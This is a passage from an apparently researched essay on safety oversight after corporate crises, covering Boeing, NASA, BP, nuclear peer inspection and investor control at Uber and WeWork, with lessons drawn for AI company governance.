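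Shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), when the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, proceed. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but according to the complaint these never reached the board. The directors had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to tell them about it. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only makes ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

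In September 2021, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The complaint, which drew on internal board documents, alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, that the board had not discussed safety regularly, and that directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

Two months after the ruling, before the case reached trial, the pension funds leading the suit announced a $237.5 million settlement. According to FPPA's *Statements on Proposed Settlement of Boeing Lawsuit* (2021), it would be the largest sum recovered in a Delaware suit of this kind. Insurers for the directors and top executives, rather than the directors themselves, paid the money to Boeing, minus legal fees, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder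 lawsuit*. Boeing also agreed to create the ombudsperson programme and to appoint another director with experience in aviation safety within a year. The court later approved the deal, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders.

The duty gives boards a strong reason to create a safety committee and record its meetings, but much less reason to find out whether the committee works, because a court asks whether they tried. It is therefore likely to produce some of the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which the structure is impressive but the work changes little.

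Directors of an AI company could face a similar claim if they had no system for learning about dangerous models. A court would probably consider safety critical to a company whose main product is a powerful model. But Blue Bell operated under detailed food safety laws. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, which the court treated as a failure to monitor business risk rather than a failure to prevent lawbreaking. Where few laws govern the safety of AI models, directors could likewise argue that the danger was a business risk.

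### What the expert panel found at Boeing

The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its 24 members came from the FAA, NASA, airlines, unions, universities and other manufacturers, and they drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents.

The panel thought the reorganisation had made the employees doing the FAA's work more independent, because it left fewer opportunities to interfere with them or punish them. But their managers could still affect their pay and their ranking for furloughs. Some engineers hardly interacted with their new supervisors and still answered to their old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. FAA staff also described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled these employees without consulting them.

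Boeing had a bigger problem with gathering information. Many employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems, but managers did not consistently enter these reports into the company's safety system. A manager could also end up investigating a complaint from within their own reporting chain. When the panel asked for data on whether the reforms for the FAA's delegates were working, Boeing provided none. It counted how many people had finished safety training but did not measure what they had learned.

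Boeing had enough people to do the delegated work, but many of the most experienced had left or retired during the pandemic. Both Boeing and the FAA were struggling to replace experienced staff. Boeing's financial incentives were also mixed, with product safety accounting for only about 4% of the annual bonus formula's payout for 2022.

Much of this concerned Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. Boeing told the FAA in 2009 that it expected a formal system to bring only small benefits, but in 2015 it promised to adopt one as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. The system was still incomplete when the panel reported. Boeing had detailed procedures for using it on product decisions, but none for identifying which business decisions might affect safety.

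The panel relied mainly on interviews, some held after Boeing's lawyers had briefed the employees, and it had no equivalent survey from before the crashes. Its findings are therefore good evidence that the reforms were incomplete, but they cannot show how much safer or less safe Boeing had become. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

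### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX at 14,830 feet. Eight of the 177 people on board Alaska Airlines flight 1282 had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the plane had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held this "door plug" in place. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened:

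1. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the door plug.
2. On 6 September, a contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets. A Boeing inspector saw that someone had only painted over them, and rejected the work.
3. By 17 September, the delay had reached senior managers. A note in the tracking system reminded staff to write a removal record before opening the plug.
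4. The next day, somebody opened the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Nobody wrote the record.
5. Somebody then closed the plug without the bolts. Because there was no removal record, nobody inspected it.

Inspection worked well on 6 September, when there was a record to compare with the rivets. It failed later because it relied on workers to report their own work. An AI company's release committee would have the same weakness if it reviewed only the launches that managers chose to refer.

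Boeing had known for years that its instructions for removing parts were confusing. They were more than 50 pages long, with more exceptions than guidance about when they applied, and Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in a decade. Between 2018 and 2023, they came up in 16 compliance cases involving the FAA. But FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at the factory in the year to September 2023 without citing these instructions. The FAA also normally destroyed records of closed violations after five years, which made old patterns harder to notice.

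Boeing identified part of the problem through its new safety management system. It started a risk review of part removals in June 2023, three months before the bolts went missing, but had not finished it when the accident happened. The NTSB called the system immature. None of the 15 factory staff and managers whose answers the NTSB summarised could explain what the system was. The FAA inspectors it interviewed had no training in overseeing such systems and had never audited Boeing's, because the system was still voluntary.

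One of the panel's criticisms was that Boeing had no detailed procedure for recognising business decisions that affect safety, which helps to explain the accident. Production had fallen sharply after the crashes and during the pandemic, and Boeing lost many experienced workers. It then hired quickly to increase production again, and many of the new workers had no manufacturing experience. This rapid hiring was a business decision with obvious effects on safety, but Boeing's head of quality did not know of any assessment of the risks.

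NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing and the FAA should have seen the deficiencies beforehand. The 16 compliance cases about the same instructions were a fairly clear warning, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

Many of the 2019 reforms addressed the design and certification problems behind the crashes, whereas the door plug was a manufacturing error. The ombudsperson, for example, served the FAA's delegates rather than the mechanics who might have noticed missing bolts. The error therefore does not show that the reforms achieved nothing. But the safety committee's mandate included manufacturing, and more than four years after the board created the committee, the reforms had not reached the factory floor.

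### The FAA gives back some of Boeing's powers

After the accident, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. This was a numerical limit enforced from outside the company, much like a bank's capital requirement. The FAA also required a plan for improving quality. Boeing chose six measures to track, including rework hours per aircraft and the amount of unfinished work when a plane left the factory. A separate rule, effective May 2024, required aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems and gave most of them three years to comply.

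The FAA has since loosened its control. It took away Boeing's power to issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022, then returned part of that power in September 2025. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026), it let Boeing certify all of these planes again (AP, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026).

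The FAA still has some leverage. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line. The same month, the transport department's inspector general began auditing how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). Returning the certificates may be a reasonable response to better work, but it also fits Coffee's prediction that oversight loosens as a crisis recedes. The two explanations will be hard to tell apart until someone independently checks the quality of the planes.

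### NASA's safety office

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued against launching in cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion. It recommended that NASA establish a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and independence from the programmes it oversaw. The head of the office would report directly to NASA's administrator.

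NASA created the office within months. But 17 years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that headquarters wrote safety policy but did not control most of the people who carried it out. Safety staff worked at NASA's space centres and depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, so a programme manager could influence how much checking the programme received. Congress's audit office had publicly criticised this arrangement in 1990, more than a decade before Columbia was lost.

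The shuttle programme's budget also lost about 40% of its purchasing power during the decade before the accident. Safety staff who disagreed with an engineering analysis often had to argue against people who had more data and more time to study it.

A piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage, but managers did not follow up. Safety representatives attended the meetings where staff discussed the foam but did not challenge the conclusion that it posed no danger to the crew. Managers in effect expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of requiring proof that it was safe, as they normally should have. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Feynman had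 criticised the same reasoning about the eroded rocket seals.

The investigators contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE staff certify that a submarine meets its safety requirements, and the managers responsible for its cost and schedule cannot waive those requirements on their own. The investigators wanted NASA to have a similar technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for the launch schedule.

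NASA changed its safety organisation again, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. That record is weak evidence that the second reform worked. Even if the risk had stayed at the engineers' old estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been 0.99^22, or about 80%.

### BP's reforms stopped at the refineries

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 in March 2005. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, on the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP had wrongly taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its equipment was safe. BP had confused personal safety, which means preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, with process safety, which means preventing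 leaks, fires and explosions in equipment that contains dangerous materials.

The panel recommended better measures of process safety and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years. BP accepted the recommendations and appointed a panel member as the monitor. As designed, this was an unusually strong check, because an outsider with relevant expertise could tell the directors whether managers were doing what they had promised.

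BP also spent more than $1 billion on the Texas City refinery. But in October 2009, the US workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million because it believed the company had failed to correct hazards there as agreed and had committed hundreds of new violations. BP disputed this and later settled parts of the case.

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Baker panel had examined only BP's five American refineries, so the monitor's job did not include offshore drilling. BP intended a new management system to improve safety across the company, but neither the panel nor the monitor had tested it on a rig.

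A presidential commission found that BP had made several late changes to the well without a formal process for assessing their combined risk. Some of BP's decisions saved time but made a blowout more likely. BP had no standard procedure for the pressure test done just before the explosion, and its supervisors and the rig's crew misread results indicating that the well was not sealed.

That same day, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work. The Chemical Safety Board later concluded that the companies, their trade associations and the offshore regulator had not learned Texas City's lesson about measuring process safety. This is the clearest example in the four cases of a reform that addressed a real problem but focused too narrowly on the place where the accident had happened.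 An AI company could repeat the mistake if it responded to a harmful public release by reviewing every release but not its internal use of more capable models.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began when a valve stuck open. Operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake before recovering. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

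Later in 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it works in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994):

1. A team of the institute's staff and experienced workers from other companies visits each plant about every two years, usually for a couple of weeks, and watches people work.
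2. The team rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives a confidential report to the company's chief executive.
3. At private meetings, the heads of the other companies learn how each plant compares with the rest.
4. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute, and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

The companies cared about safety at each other's plants because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them and damage their business. The inspectors were part of the industry but did not depend on the company they were inspecting, and they knew enough to recognise poor work. Overseers who are both independent and well informed are hard to find, and this arrangement is a promising way to get them.

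The institute cannot close a plant, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Rees describes how the institute criticised Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's president and chairman soon left. Pressure from other companies apparently worked much better once the commission had acted.

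The institute keeps its inspection findings confidential, which makes companies speak more openly to its inspectors. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold the institute's reports from a public interest group. The regulator can see important information, but outsiders cannot check whether a poor rating led to improvements.

American reactors did improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. How much of this the institute caused is disputed, because there are several other plausible explanations:

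- The regulator became stricter at the same time. It required changes to equipment and control rooms, better training and more inspectors based at the plants.
- A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so companies had a financial reason to avoid the faults that cause emergency shutdowns.
- Many reactors were fairly new in 1980, and staff may simply have learned to run them better.
- Some poor performers closed, which raised the average for the rest.
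- Plants could avoid some automatic shutdowns by adjusting the settings that triggered them, which might or might not make an accident less likely.

Competition and changes of ownership may also have helped, but mostly later. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that selling plants to new owners did not make them less safe, and that some safety measures improved. Most of these sales happened around 2000, so they cannot explain why emergency shutdowns fell in the 1980s.

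Every company with a working reactor joined the institute, so there is no comparison group. Rees's interviews and the Peach Bottom case make it likely that the institute helped, but they don't show how much. Its inspections also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole through almost the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had taken years to develop, and the regulator had missed it too.

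Having few small faults does not guarantee protection from a rare disaster. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's reactors had some of the world's lowest rates of emergency shutdown, but this did not protect the plant from a tsunami higher than its defences. Counting common incidents is still useful when they share causes with the disaster, as seal erosion on earlier shuttle flights did with the loss of Challenger.

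### Comparing the four cases

| | Boeing, 2019–2023 | NASA, 1986–2003 | BP, 2007–2010 | Nuclear institute, since 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Board committee with a broad mandate | Headquarters office with little control over safety staff elsewhere | Monitor reported to the board, but only on US refineries | Could not close plants, but the regulator could |
| Information | Staff distrusted the reporting portal; few measures of results | Safety staff had less data than the engineers they checked | Injury rates hid the risk of explosions | Inspectors visited plants and watched the work |
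| Independence | Better, but managers still affected delegates' pay | Programmes paid for much of their own oversight | Strong for the monitor | Inspectors from other companies, with a shared interest in avoiding accidents |
| Staff and money | Enough staff, but less experience | Shrinking budget | Heavy spending at Texas City | Industry funding and experts on loan |
| Record of use | Review of part removals began but did not finish in time | Safety staff did not challenge the foam decision | No role in offshore drilling | Repeated inspections; helped to force out managers at Peach Bottom |

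The clearest difference between the nuclear institute and the others is how information reached the overseers. The institute sent people to look for problems, whereas Boeing's inspectors relied on workers to file a record and NASA's safety staff relied on the programme's own analysis. The institute was also backed by a regulator that could shut a plant, and its members would suffer if the institute failed. It did not stand out for its formal authority at the top, and if anything had less than Boeing's committee.

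Those conditions may be hard to copy. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by telling another company about a mistake. The commission on Deepwater Horizon wanted the oil industry to create a similar institute, but warned that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology. It also thought that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, was the wrong body to run one. The industry then set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. AI companies resemble oil companies more than electricity companies, because they compete for the same customers and want to keep their methods secret. But like nuclear companies, they fear that one company's disaster could bring strict regulation for everyone.

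The comparison cannot show how often reforms after accidents fail. Suppose 100 companies reform after an accident, and the reforms cut the chance of another serious accident within ten years from 20% to 10%. About ten companies would still have one, and investigators would report on those ten failures but not on the ten accidents that the reforms prevented. Exxon may be one of the successes that such reports leave out. It rebuilt its safety management after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, and the Deepwater Horizon commission later praised the result, but no official inquiry has studied its reforms the way investigators studied BP's.

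Four cases also cannot show which of the tests matters most. NASA's safety office lacked both money and independence, so we cannot tell from its failure whether fixing one of them would have been enough. The nuclear institute differed from the other three in its inspectors, regulator, insurance and technology all at once. Estimating how much a similar check would reduce the risk at an AI company would require many more cases, including companies whose reforms worked and companies that never reformed.

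## Studies of how investors gain control when a company is in trouble

Thousands of companies have lost some control to the people who finance them, far more than the handful of accidents that investigators have reconstructed in detail. Financing contracts often state in advance what will trigger this loss of control, so researchers can study how bargaining power changes a company's rules without first looking at who won. That avoids the hindsight that weakens the bargaining account. Most of this research measures investment, cash flow and dismissals, and only a few studies look at safety.

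### Why a founder agrees to lose control

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) sets out the standard model. A founder with no money seeks funds from a wealthy investor. Neither can foresee every decision the company will face, so they cannot write the right choices into their contract and must agree instead on who will choose. The investor cares only about money, but the founder also gets private benefits. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives as examples personal satisfaction, a better reputation and the power to give jobs to friends.

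Suppose the company can either continue with its project or sell itself:

| | Investors' return | Founder's private benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Sell | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A founder in control would continue, but investors in control would sell, because they gain 20 from a sale even though the total falls from 80 to 70. In principle, the founder could prevent this loss by paying the investors 25 not to sell. Both sides would be better off, since continuing is worth 30 to the founder. But the founder has no cash, which is why they needed an investor, and they cannot hand over the satisfaction they get from continuing. Investors do have cash, so if a sale would bring in 100, they could pay a reluctant founder 40 to agree to it.

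This seems to favour leaving the founder in charge, since investors can buy the founder off when it matters. The trouble is that the payment comes out of the investors' return, and if they expect this they may refuse to invest at all. Suppose the numbers above describe good times, and bad times are equally likely. In bad times, continuing earns investors only 20, while a sale still brings in 70. The company should now sell, but a founder in control could demand up to 50 for agreeing. Goldstein, in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture slides, compares three ways of allocating control, which give these results here:

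| Who decides | Investors' return in good times | Investors' return in bad times | Investors' average | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the founder | 50 | 20 | 35 | 75 |
| Always the investors | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The founder in good times, the investors in bad times | 50 | 70 | 60 | 75 |

If the company needs 55 to start, investors will not finance it if the founder always keeps control. They will finance it if they always have control, but they will then sell it in good times, when it should continue. If control passes to them only in bad times, the company gets its funding and whoever is in control makes the best decision in both good and bad times. In practice, the contract needs a sign of trouble that a court can verify, such as low earnings. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* (Vauhkonen, 2002) also showed that the model's main result holds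 only under an additional condition.

Investors in control would override a benefit to the public in the same way. Suppose an AI company can release a model now, which earns investors 70, or hold it back, which earns them 50 and spares the public harm worth 30. The investors would release it. The public would gain by paying them to wait, but nobody in the negotiation can make that offer for the public. Investors would hold the model back if releasing it exposed them to more than 20 in expected fines and lawsuits. Founders can't be relied on to protect the public either, because their private benefit may come from launching first.

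### The terms of venture contracts

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) compared such models with actual contracts. They examined 213 investments, most made between 1996 and early 1999, by 14 American venture capital firms in 119 young companies. Venture investors typically had a claim on about half of a company's value, founders 30%, and employees and others the rest. Control rights followed a different pattern, shifting towards the investors if the company did badly.

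| Share of investments in which... | Normally, or if managers meet their targets | If the company does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investors control most board seats | 25% | 36% |
| Founders control most board seats | 14% | 12% |
| Venture investors hold most votes | 53% | 69% |
| Founders hold most votes | 24% | 12% |

In one contract, for example, investors gained voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed level. Investors could also apply financial pressure. In about 15% of the investments, they released part of their funding only if the company met certain conditions. In 79%, they could demand repayment, typically after five years. About a third of those contracts let them take over the board or sell the company if it failed to pay.

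Investors also agreed to give up their extra control rights if the company succeeded. In 95% of the investments, their special shares would turn into ordinary ones if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three times the share price they had paid. They would still keep their share of the profits.

This is good evidence that control can move separately from ownership, but weaker evidence about how often investors use their rights, because the researchers collected contracts and not histories of board fights. The venture firms also had existing relationships with the researchers, and most chose which deals to share. Founders of the most sought-after companies, such as those of Uber and WeWork, later negotiated far better terms.

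Hart points out that the model does not require control to pass to investors in bad times. A very successful company may outgrow its founder, and investors would then have the most to gain from taking control. Hart suggests that contracts avoid this because founders would have little reason to work hard if success got them replaced. The usual practice of giving investors control in bad times is therefore a compromise between the investors' return and the founder's effort. Nobody designed it to limit danger to the public, which in an AI company may be greatest when the company is doing well.

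### What lenders do after a broken promise

A lender normally has no vote and relies instead on covenants, which are promises the company makes in the loan agreement, such as keeping its net worth above $1 billion. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, even if the company has made every payment on time. Lenders rarely do so, but the threat lets them renegotiate the loan.

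In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) describe a typical case from 2005. Digital Generation Systems had more debt than its loan covenant allowed. In return for overlooking this, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could spend on equipment and other long-term assets. The company was far from bankruptcy and had strong cash flow the next year.

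Covenants also let researchers compare companies just either side of a threshold, as with the size limit for section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The main difference here is that lenders have gained power over one of the two groups. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) used this approach with loans to more than 1,000 American companies between 1994 and 2005, and found that investment fell by 13% after a breach. The fall was concentrated in companies whose lenders had more reason to distrust them. Quarterly investment fell by 1.7% of existing capital at companies that were new to their lender, but by only 0.2% at long-standing customers.

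Lenders also seem to influence who runs the company. Nini and colleagues studied covenant breaches that American public companies reported between 1996 and 2008, when nearly 40% of the companies had at least one. Before a breach, the chance that a company would force out its chief executive was steady at about 1.5%. It rose above 3% in the quarter of the breach and to about 4% in the next. Poor results could explain some of this rise, but a breach raised the risk of dismissal twice as much as a very large fall in cash flow did. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* gives the example of Krispy Kreme, which replaced its chief executive with a turnaround specialist as a concession to its creditors.

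Companies often did better after lenders intervened. Operating cash flow had been falling for five quarters before companies breached their loan terms, but within three quarters of the breach it had risen by an annualized 5% of assets. Their shares beat comparable investments by about 5% a year. Some rebound is normal after a bad spell, but Nini and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it could not explain the improvement. In the version published in 2012, they concluded that lenders' actions raised the value of the average company in breach.

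Research on where companies make cuts supports this. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used US census data on individual workplaces and found that companies mainly cut jobs and investment in secondary business lines and at less productive sites. Mariano and Tribo add that creditors may encourage investment at companies with good growth prospects. A badly managed company can therefore benefit from losing control to its creditors. But these studies measure success by cash flow, productivity and share prices. An AI company that cancelled an expensive safety programme would improve its cash flow immediately, and might look better on all three measures until something went wrong.

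Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano, in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, studied 597 large companies and found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24% after a company breached the terms of a loan. The new directors were independent of the managers, which is the usual test of better oversight, but they may not have been independent of the lenders. Most had links to the creditors, usually through positions at other companies that borrowed from the same banks. Companies with new directors also tended to adopt policies that creditors like, such as paying less out to shareholders. The researchers caution that this does not prove the lenders chose the directors, because a company might want a director who knows how to deal with its bank. If an AI company adds independent directors during a funding crisis, it is worth checking whether they have ties to the funders.

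Lenders can also restrict a company without taking control. In much of the riskier corporate debt, crossing a threshold triggers specific limits on the borrower, but shareholders keep their control rights. *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects* (Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli, 2023) found that investment still fell suddenly and significantly after borrowers crossed the threshold. A safety rule might work the same way, limiting what a company can do after a bad test result without changing who sits on the board.

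### Whether lenders make companies safer

Studies disagree about whether safety improves or worsens after a company breaches a debt covenant. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) covers 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after a breach, workplace safety violations rose by 22% and the value of penalties by 83%. Violations increased only at companies that had no credit rating or a lot of debt, which would find it hardest to borrow elsewhere.

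The likely explanations seem to be that the company spends less on safety, or that it cuts jobs and overloads the people who remain. Falato and Liang (2016), in *Do Creditor Rights Increase Employment Risk?*, found large job cuts after breaches, especially where employees had little bargaining power. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise found that safety suffered less where more workers belonged to a union. But their data come from the federal regulator's enforcement cases rather than a full count of injuries. Job cuts could also lead to more complaints and inspections, which would raise the number of cases even if the work were no more dangerous.

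*From debt breaches to employee safety* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that creditors improve workplace safety after a breach. In *Operating Risk and the Rights of Lenders to Control It*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Stephen Karolyi and John Sedunov also found that companies took fewer operational risks. The probability of problems within a year fell by as much as 10%. They argue that lenders have good reason to be cautious because they share the losses from a risky decision but gain nothing extra if it succeeds.

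The two sets of findings might be compatible. A lender cares about an accident big enough to threaten repayment, such as an oil spill, but may hardly notice a rise in injuries that cost the company little. Shareholders have less reason for caution because they keep the profits when a gamble succeeds and, in a limited company, can lose only what they invested. Evidence that lenders reduce operational risk therefore gives little reason to expect the same at an AI company whose main investors hold shares.

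A shortage of money can harm safety whoever is in charge. Cohn and Wardlaw (2013) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and when it unexpectedly ran short of cash, and fell when it had a windfall. Comparing companies just above and below a covenant limit should separate the effect of lenders' power from that of hardship, but the conflicting results suggest that nobody has done this conclusively for safety.

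### Uber in 2017

Uber, the ride-hailing company, shows how investors can take power from a founder who has been careful to keep it. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive, held shares with ten votes each, and in 2016 investors let him fill three extra seats on the board. In February 2017, a former engineer named Susan Fowler published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and the company's failure to deal with it. The board hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate. In June the board adopted all of his recommendations, including an independent chair and a committee to oversee ethics and culture.

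Adopting them did not settle who controlled the company. A week later, five large investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark demanded Kalanick's resignation. He stepped down as chief executive but remained a director with the right to fill the extra seats. In August, Benchmark sued in Delaware to cancel that right, alleging that Kalanick had obtained it by hiding misconduct from investors. He denied this. In late September, with the dispute in arbitration, he filled two of the seats without consulting the rest of the board.

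The Japanese technology investor SoftBank helped settle the dispute by offering to buy a large stake if Uber changed its rules. The board approved the changes on 3 October. Every share would carry one vote, and the board would grow from 11 seats to 17, with two for SoftBank. Kalanick later agreed that future appointments to the three seats would need approval from a majority of the board, and Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit.

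SoftBank and its partners completed their Uber deal in January 2018. They bought most of their shares through a tender offer, an open offer to buy existing shareholders' shares at a fixed price. The price valued Uber at about $48 billion, roughly 30% less than its previous valuation. Many shareholders accepted because they rarely had a chance to sell shares in a private company. Kalanick sold about $1.4 billion of shares and Benchmark about $900 million.

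Investors clearly gained. They removed the founder from management, ended the extra votes, obtained board seats and had a chance to sell their shares. Oversight also improved, mainly because it became harder for one person to dominate the board. In November 2017, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed that hackers had stolen data on 57 million people a year earlier, and that Uber had paid them $100,000 and kept the theft secret. An outside law firm working for the board had uncovered the theft.

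Uber still had problems with physical safety. In March 2018, two months after the SoftBank deal closed, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB put most of the blame on the test driver, who had been looking at a phone. But it also found that Uber's self-driving unit had an inadequate safety culture, with no safety division and no manager responsible for assessing risks. The unit had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

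A new board could hardly have fixed all this in two months, so the crash does not show that the reforms failed. But it did expose an omission in the deal, whose main terms gave no one the job of checking the test cars. The negotiators had instead argued for months over votes, seats and share sales.

### WeWork in 2019

WeWork, which rents out shared offices, had a similar founder but a much more urgent need for money. In August 2019 it published documents for a planned stock market listing. They showed that its chief executive, Adam Neumann, had shares with 20 votes each and owned stakes in buildings that WeWork leased. If he died or became incapacitated, his wife would help choose his successor.

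Investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, but it now struggled to find buyers at less than half that. It cut Neumann's votes to ten per share to try to save the listing. In late September, Neumann resigned as chief executive and accepted a further cut to three per share, and WeWork cancelled the listing. Without the money it had expected to raise, it was weeks from running out of cash.

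SoftBank, already WeWork's largest outside investor, agreed to rescue the company in October. It promised $5 billion in loans, brought forward a $1.5 billion investment and offered to buy up to $3 billion of shares from other holders. Marcelo Claure, a SoftBank executive, became WeWork's executive chairman. SoftBank would own about 80% of the company, but it structured the deal so that it would not hold a majority of the votes.

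When Neumann left the board, he received the right to sell up to $970 million of shares in the offer and a consulting agreement worth $185 million. This roughly fits Aghion and Bolton's model, which predicts that if a founder still has control in bad times, investors with cash have to pay the founder to give it up. WeWork's employees had much less bargaining power, and the company announced 2,400 job cuts the following month.

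Neumann's departure improved oversight somewhat, because he had an obvious conflict of interest as both WeWork's chief executive and its landlord. But WeWork now depended on SoftBank, and someone needed to check SoftBank's power. In April 2020, SoftBank refused to complete the $3 billion share purchase, arguing that WeWork had not met the conditions. Two WeWork directors, acting as a special committee, sued SoftBank in the company's name.

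WeWork then appointed a second committee, which concluded that the company should drop the case. Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to allow this in December 2020, and SoftBank settled two months later by agreeing to buy about half as many shares. The original committee had successfully resisted the company's main funder, but it had help from a court, and one of its two members was a partner at Benchmark, which wanted to sell its own WeWork shares. That director therefore had a financial reason to fight, which someone defending public safety would usually lack.

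| | What investors gained | What oversight gained | What remained missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Equal votes, two SoftBank seats, a chance to sell shares and a new chief executive | A board that the founder could not dominate; disclosure of the data theft | Anyone responsible for safety in the self-driving unit |
| WeWork | SoftBank's control of the rescue and most of the shares | An end to the founder's extra votes and conflicts of interest | A dependable check on SoftBank |

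### The instruments investors use

Investors at both companies combined several instruments, and each creates leverage in a different way.

| Instrument | How it works | Possible effect on a safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on new money | The investor pays only if the company changes its rules or leaders, as SoftBank required at Uber. A funding rescue at Stability AI in 2024 also brought in new leaders. | The company may accept a weaker check because it cannot survive without the money |
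| Tender offers | The investor offers to buy shares from existing holders. Employees and early investors who want to sell then have a reason to support the investor's terms. | People who might have defended the check stand to lose money if the deal collapses |
| Board seats | The investor appoints directors, who see confidential information and can vote on the choice of chief executive | More independence from managers, but possibly less from investors |
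| Vetoes | The company needs the investor's consent for major steps such as a sale or an issue of new shares | The investor can block a reform that would transfer power to a safety body |
| Conversion deadlines | Shares turn into debt, or the investor can demand repayment, unless the company restructures or goes public by a certain date. OpenAI later accepted such a deadline. | Directors have less time to negotiate, and refusing becomes more expensive every month |
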